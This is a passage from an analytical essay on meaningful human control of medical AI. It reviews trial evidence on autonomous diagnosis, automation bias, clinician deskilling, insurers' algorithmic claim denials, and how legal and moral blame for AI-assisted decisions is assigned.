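This reply misses part of Sparrow's argument. He objects that nobody could justly be held responsible for killings by autonomous weapons, and he does not assume that the weapons are inaccurate. He notes that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but he still thinks it wrong to send one. A low risk of error therefore does not answer his objection, although the comparison with drugs shows that the objection has less force in medicine.

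The test of acceptable risk fits medicine better, because doctors and regulators already judge drugs and devices by weighing harms against benefits. But someone has to decide what risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow stricter standards for machines than for people. Suppose that doctors seriously harm five in 1,000 patients and a system would harm three. If machines were allowed to harm no more than two, the hospital would have to keep the doctors, and two more patients in every 1,000 would suffer serious harm than with the system. The hospital would need to give them a good reason. One possible reason is that a software fault can simultaneously affect every hospital that uses the software, whereas doctors tend to make different mistakes.

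An acceptable average outcome also does not show who bears the risk or whether they agreed to it. The test is therefore most useful when it includes consent and fairness as well as the number of people harmed. Under this broader test, whether a system may be used without meaningful human control depends largely on evidence about how patients fare with and without a clinician.

### Comparing systems, clinicians and both together

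In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft describes a study of its system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

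The second result matters more for everyday care, because few patients resemble the diagnostic puzzles in a medical journal. But unlike simulated patients, real patients may leave before a test, misremember when their pain began or get sicker because a doctor ordered the wrong procedure. A correct diagnosis also helps only if the right treatment follows. The system was much better than these physicians at diagnosing simulated cases, but we cannot infer from this how many real patients would recover if it worked alone.

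Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) compared all three arrangements in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage five written cases, based on real patients, with or without GPT-4, an older language model. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, though the results were compatible with physicians scoring up to seven points higher or nine points lower than the model.

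Trials with real patients usually keep a clinician involved. The largest in breast screening is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, one radiologist read most scans, and two read those the software rated as highest risk. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

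Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues, who published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore also counted cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This showed that screening with AI support was no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it was better. The trial is good evidence that many scans do not need a second radiologist, but it did not test whether they need a radiologist at all, which is the issue with software like Vara's.

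OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. The study did not find a significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. Fewer errors should eventually benefit patients, but most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so the effect on their health is hard to detect.

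Systems working alone now beat physicians by a wide margin on some simulated diagnoses, so we can no longer safely assume that adding a physician improves the answer. But the large trials with real patients tested systems working with clinicians, so a hospital that removed the clinician would be using a system in a way those trials didn't test. Whether clinicians catch a system's errors is a separate question.

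### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Screening for diabetic eye disease is one of the few areas where a system has worked for years without a clinician's judgement. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In 2018, the US drug and device regulator authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the disease. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

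Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, an autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, on 900 patients at ten primary care sites in a developer-funded study. It detected 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not. Specialists examine the patients it refers, so they can correct its false alarms. But no one routinely checks for the cases it misses, and about 13 in 100 patients with more than mild disease would be told to come back in a year.

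Whether a system that no one meaningfully controls may be used depends on what would happen to patients without it. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate test by an autonomous system or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second group. Of those in the first group with an abnormal result, 64% then saw a specialist.

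By a rough calculation, usual care would get 22 of every 100 patients with the disease to a specialist. If the system detected 87 of the 100 and 64% of those followed its advice, about 56 would see a specialist. The two trials studied different age groups, so the real figure could be higher or lower, but the system would have to perform far worse to lose its advantage where so few people see a specialist. The 13 cases the system missed would be much harder to justify where nearly everyone already sees one.

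It is also fairly clear who answers for errors. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, has said it accepts liability for the system's performance when clinics use it as intended. The clinic remains responsible for taking the photographs properly and making sure referrals go through. A patient whose disease the system missed could therefore seek compensation from the company, but she would probably also want the clinic to explain why it had trusted the result.

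Most of the positions can accept this use because someone is responsible for the system, the evidence comes from real patients, and the software performs one narrow task. Verdicchio and Perin would still object that no doctor takes part when the software clears a patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues might object too, although the software mainly addresses what can be wrong with the patient and leaves treatment to a specialist. Both objections would be stronger if patients did not know that software had read their photographs, or could not ask for a specialist instead.

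### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot is harder to defend on present evidence. Patients may suffer if they run out of a drug because they cannot get an appointment, but renewing a prescription, though it looks routine, is also a decision about what should be done. A patient may have become pregnant, started another medicine or developed a side effect since her doctor first prescribed the drug, and the software has to detect such changes.

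At the rates reported for the pilot's first five months, 1,000 requests to Doctronic's software would lead to 720 recommended renewals, and the reviewing physicians would dispute about 65 of them. If physicians later checked only a random tenth of cases, they would see six or seven of the 65, and the rest would go unreviewed. A disputed renewal is not necessarily harmful, since two physicians might disagree about it. To interpret the rate of disputes, we would need to know how often physicians disagree with each other and what happened to the patients.

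Responsibility for errors is less clear here than in eye screening. Normally, the licensed professional who renews a prescription answers for it, and a licensing board can discipline her. Utah waived the rules that would have required this arrangement. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI system. Insurance can compensate a patient, but a board cannot question software or suspend its licence. Instead, the company would have to answer for how the software works, and the state officials who approved the pilot would have to answer for letting it work without a physician.

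In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state's medical board wants the pilot stopped. The state has instead expanded its experiment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

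The company at least partly meets Lang and colleagues' condition if it accepts responsibility for errors, but an insurance policy and a measure of agreement are not enough to meet the test of acceptable risk. Utah could randomly assign eligible patients to renewal by the software or by a physician and compare how many in each group had dangerous reactions, went without their medicine or needed emergency care. Until it has the results, it would be safer to keep physician review for drugs that could do serious harm if wrongly renewed.

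## Whether supervising clinicians have the control expected of them

Having physicians review Utah's riskier renewals would protect patients only if the physicians caught and corrected the software's mistakes. To do that, a clinician needs enough time to look at the case, information that does not come from the system, the skill to recognise the error, and the authority to overrule the software. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* lists competence, sufficient information about the system and its output, and the freedom to depart from its advice among the conditions for a doctor's independent judgement. The need for time comes from a NATO research group's definition, which *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) cites. Under that definition, people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence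 what a system does.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should count against it. Researchers give clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow the wrong advice. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rate measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians in another hospital would accept wrong advice.

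### Time

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Each time, they had to hurry through half of the images. The AI's estimates improved their work overall, but at a rate of about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Hurrying made these errors larger, because the experts relied more heavily on the AI's number, but it did not make them more common. More time might therefore reduce the size of these errors but not their frequency, at least when the answer is a number.

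Time also affects whether clinicians use the explanations a system offers. Van der Waa and colleagues simulated an emergency unit during a pandemic, with too few resources for everyone. Experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor and worked with a software agent to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The researchers compared three divisions of work that gave the agent different degrees of autonomy, including one in which it only advised, the most limited of the three.

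The nurses felt in control when they soon saw the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect this was because the nurses were short of time or trusted the agent too much. The exploratory study, based largely on interviews, recorded how much control the nurses felt they had, but a nurse could feel fully in control and still miss the agent's mistakes.

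### Independent information

A supervisor is most useful if she tends to be right when the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists usually failed to correct an AI system's errors. They diagnosed lung tissue with and without the system's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In those 120 cases, the pathologists gave the right diagnosis 26 times and the system's wrong one 93 times.

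Automation bias explains little of this. Only 12 of the pathologists' 93 wrong answers had been right before they saw the prediction, and the other 81 had already been wrong. Without help, the pathologists were wrong about 17% of the time overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, they would have been right alone in about 99 of the 120 cases, but they were right alone in at most 39. The difficult slides were probably difficult for both. The system still did much more good than harm, since pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses with its help and changed 32 from right to wrong. But they were a weak check on it, and being more willing to disagree with it would not have helped much.

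Agreement between the clinician and the system can also be misleading. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which a clinician makes a mistake, the system makes the same one, and the clinician takes the agreement as proof that she was right. Rosenbacke's group estimated that this happens in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

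Even clinicians who have other sources of information may not use them enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to judge its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could use ordinary reference materials and consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

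These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received recommendations without added errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 23 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which means many were misled by advice they had chosen to read. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

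One remedy is to give physicians a second source. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training also saw six recommendations, three of them wrong. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The traffic light helped them decide which recommendations to check more closely, but it also moved part of the checking from the physician to additional software. It would help little with an error that all the models shared.

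### Do explanations help?

If a system explains its answer, a clinician might be able to see where it went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's errors were left in.

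| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave the system's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list, the figures refer to the diagnosis at the top.

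Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors override errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did override more errors than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, which may have seemed complete. But they repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis. Their higher accuracy seems to come mostly from accepting correct advice more often. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format, and a radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone. Other research is also mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

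Whether clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's may also matter. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Seeing it first made more physicians "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when a language model explained the advice. However, this measure also counts physicians who did not defer but could not diagnose the few cases the AI got wrong. Writing down an opinion first is an easy precaution, but final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, so this study does not show that it leads to better diagnoses.

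### The skill to spot an error

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real system would rarely be wrong that often, so the figures are not estimates of error in practice, but they do show that many years of reading mammograms were not enough protection against wrong suggestions.

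In another experiment, experience seems to have protected readers completely from the software's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with brain scans on which the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the mark, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases, though with only 30 readings in each, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller difference between experience levels in radiography, where wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

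The physicians in the skin study also seemed to resist wrong advice, which had almost no effect on their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, they named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, and a physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another scores the same as before. Their expertise may still have helped them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author, Orson Xu, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced people it may become part of the evidence.

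The best evidence that clinicians can catch errors comes from cardiology. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a Google language model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists who supervise the model usually identify such errors, and that the two together make fewer errors overall. Some fabrications were easy to check, such as when the model described a feature that the scan report did not mention. Cardiologists who had the report had the independent information that the pathologists lacked.

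Experts can also be too ready to disagree with the system. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer), reports that examiners rejected correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct first opinion even though the system agreed with it. If a hospital only tells its staff to be more sceptical, they may therefore accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

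### Loss of skill after routine use

Working with AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need to supervise it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the proportion in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. Differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

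A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), examined the same worry by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. The before and after figures did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate stayed at 27% to 28% throughout.

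The Norwegian doctors thus showed no loss of skill, but they did not keep the improvement the software had brought. The results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but they do not rule out a smaller one, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed. The results also do not cover trainees who have never worked without AI and may never acquire the skill at all. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on clinical reasoning, call this danger "never-skilling", as distinct from losing a skill already acquired. They acknowledge that the evidence for both dangers is still at an early stage.

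### Authority to overrule

In most of these experiments, clinicians could reject the advice without giving a reason or annoying anyone. At work, disagreeing may have more serious consequences. American doctors who use NarxCare, for instance, can decide whether to prescribe opioids, but they can put their licence at risk by prescribing them to a patient with a high risk score.

Employers can also pressure staff to follow an algorithm. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep elderly patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. UnitedHealth says that the algorithm is only a guide and that physicians make the coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let families sue the company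 for breach of contract but dismissed several other claims.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

At the American insurer Cigna, doctors' control over claim denials was almost entirely nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would cover a given test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

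Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. This makes the decision less dangerous than a missed tumour, although a patient may still receive a bill she cannot afford. Reviewing claims after treatment does not give the doctor a larger part in the decision. He had the skill and formal authority to reject a denial, but he did not have the time, and with the file closed he had no information about the patient.

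Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including the claim that Cigna had left decisions to an algorithm when its plans promised that a medical director would make them. The ruling did not decide whether the patients' allegations were true.

Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has also barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its own assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

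The law thus requires skill and independent information as well as a human decision. It sets no minimum time, but a doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Enforcement will be difficult, because a record that a doctor opened the file does not prove that the doctor considered it. Many employers also pay their health plans' claims themselves, and federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

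### What this means for the clinician's culpability

These experiments measure how often groups of clinicians catch errors, so they cannot establish whether a particular doctor could have caught a particular error. Some radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated the image correctly despite a wrong suggestion. The findings therefore give reason to doubt that a clinician who missed an error was careless, but they do not excuse everyone who misses one.

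If blame requires control, the four needs help identify what the clinician controlled. A trainee who studied a mammogram carefully and was then misled by the software lacked the skill to do better, so she is probably not to blame. An experienced radiologist who had the time and skill to read the scan but accepted the software's result without doing so is much more open to blame, because she controlled whether to look. The result is similar on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, where control depends on whether the way a person reached her decision responds to reasons. Accepting results without reading the scan does not respond to anything in it. The drunk driver reply then applies, because the radiologist chose to work that way.

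The same reasoning applies to the claims doctor. He controlled whether he signed a medical judgement he had not made, and he can be blamed for signing it, though less so if he would have lost his job by refusing. He did not control whether a given denial was correct, because he would have signed it whatever the file contained.

If the duty to secure control comes first, much of the blame shifts to those who arranged the work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would count the insurer's managers as enablers, who are at fault for the control gap even if every denial is correct. The published experiments strengthen the case against such managers, because a hospital that gives a trainee an AI system and relies on her to catch its mistakes can now foresee that she will miss many. The clinician would still have some duties, such as telling the hospital that she has too little time to check.

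On Kiener's view, all these clinicians are answerable, since each had a duty to protect the patient from this kind of error and contributed to it. But some can give a better answer than others. The trainee can explain what she saw in the image and why she changed her mind, whereas the claims doctor can only say that he signed. He also could not make up for this by taking responsibility for the software in advance. Under Wiliński and Ranisch's conditions, he would have to be able to fulfil the duties involved, which he cannot do without seeing the file.

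### Blame for the nearest human

In practice, people may not draw such distinctions and may treat the clinician as a "moral crumple zone", blaming her for failures elsewhere because she was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who introduced the term, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral one protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a control-room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was still open, yet the operators received much of the blame.

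Lawton and colleagues (2024), who include Habli and Porter, apply a related idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A patient who is harmed may find it easier to sue the clinician who made the final decision than the company that wrote the software. The clinician then draws legal liability away from the company, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer's processor. A liability sink is defined by who pays, rather than by the blame and damage to reputation that concern a moral crumple zone, so a doctor with good insurance could be a liability sink without being a moral crumple zone.

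Xu and colleagues call the same mismatch a "responsibility paradox". The physician remains accountable for a decision shaped by systems that she did not design and cannot fully inspect. The worry is plausible, but it is supported more by argument than by evidence of how often clinicians are blamed for failures that were not theirs. In the insurance lawsuits, patients sued the companies and not the doctors who signed the denials, which is evidence against the worry. A misread scan may be different, since the patient is more likely to know of one doctor who made the decision.

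### What mock jurors do

Experiments with mock jurors offer some evidence on how people assign blame. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The figure was 73% when an AI system had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, and 50% when the system had missed it too. The 50% figure did not differ significantly from the result without AI. The pattern was similar for lung cancer.

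This partly matches how much control the radiologist had. A warning from the system gives her more information and so a better chance to avoid the mistake. The jurors also took the quality of the warning into account, and fewer sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when they learned how often the system raised false alarms. But a system that misses a bleed may falsely reassure a radiologist, and the jurors did not clearly blame her less for that. The experiment also did not vary how much time she had or how free she was to disagree, so it does not show whether jurors would excuse someone whose control was only nominal.

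An earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, varied the AI's advice and the physician's response. About 2,000 American adults read about a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. They judged her more favourably if she had given the standard treatment, and also if she had followed the AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care therefore protected her, but rejecting advice to depart from it gave her no similar protection.

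Neither experiment shows whom we should blame. Someone who thinks capacities determine responsibility can say the jurors were mistaken whenever they ignored what the doctor could have known or done. The verdicts should matter more to someone who bases responsibility on our practices, but that person can still ask whether the blame was fitting. The mock jurors also read a short summary by themselves, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another.

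The verdicts may nevertheless change how doctors behave. A radiologist who knows that jurors are harsher on doctors who overrule a correct warning has a reason to order further tests whenever the software flags something, even if she is fairly sure the warning is wrong. She would still have the formal authority to overrule the software, but she would be less free to use it.
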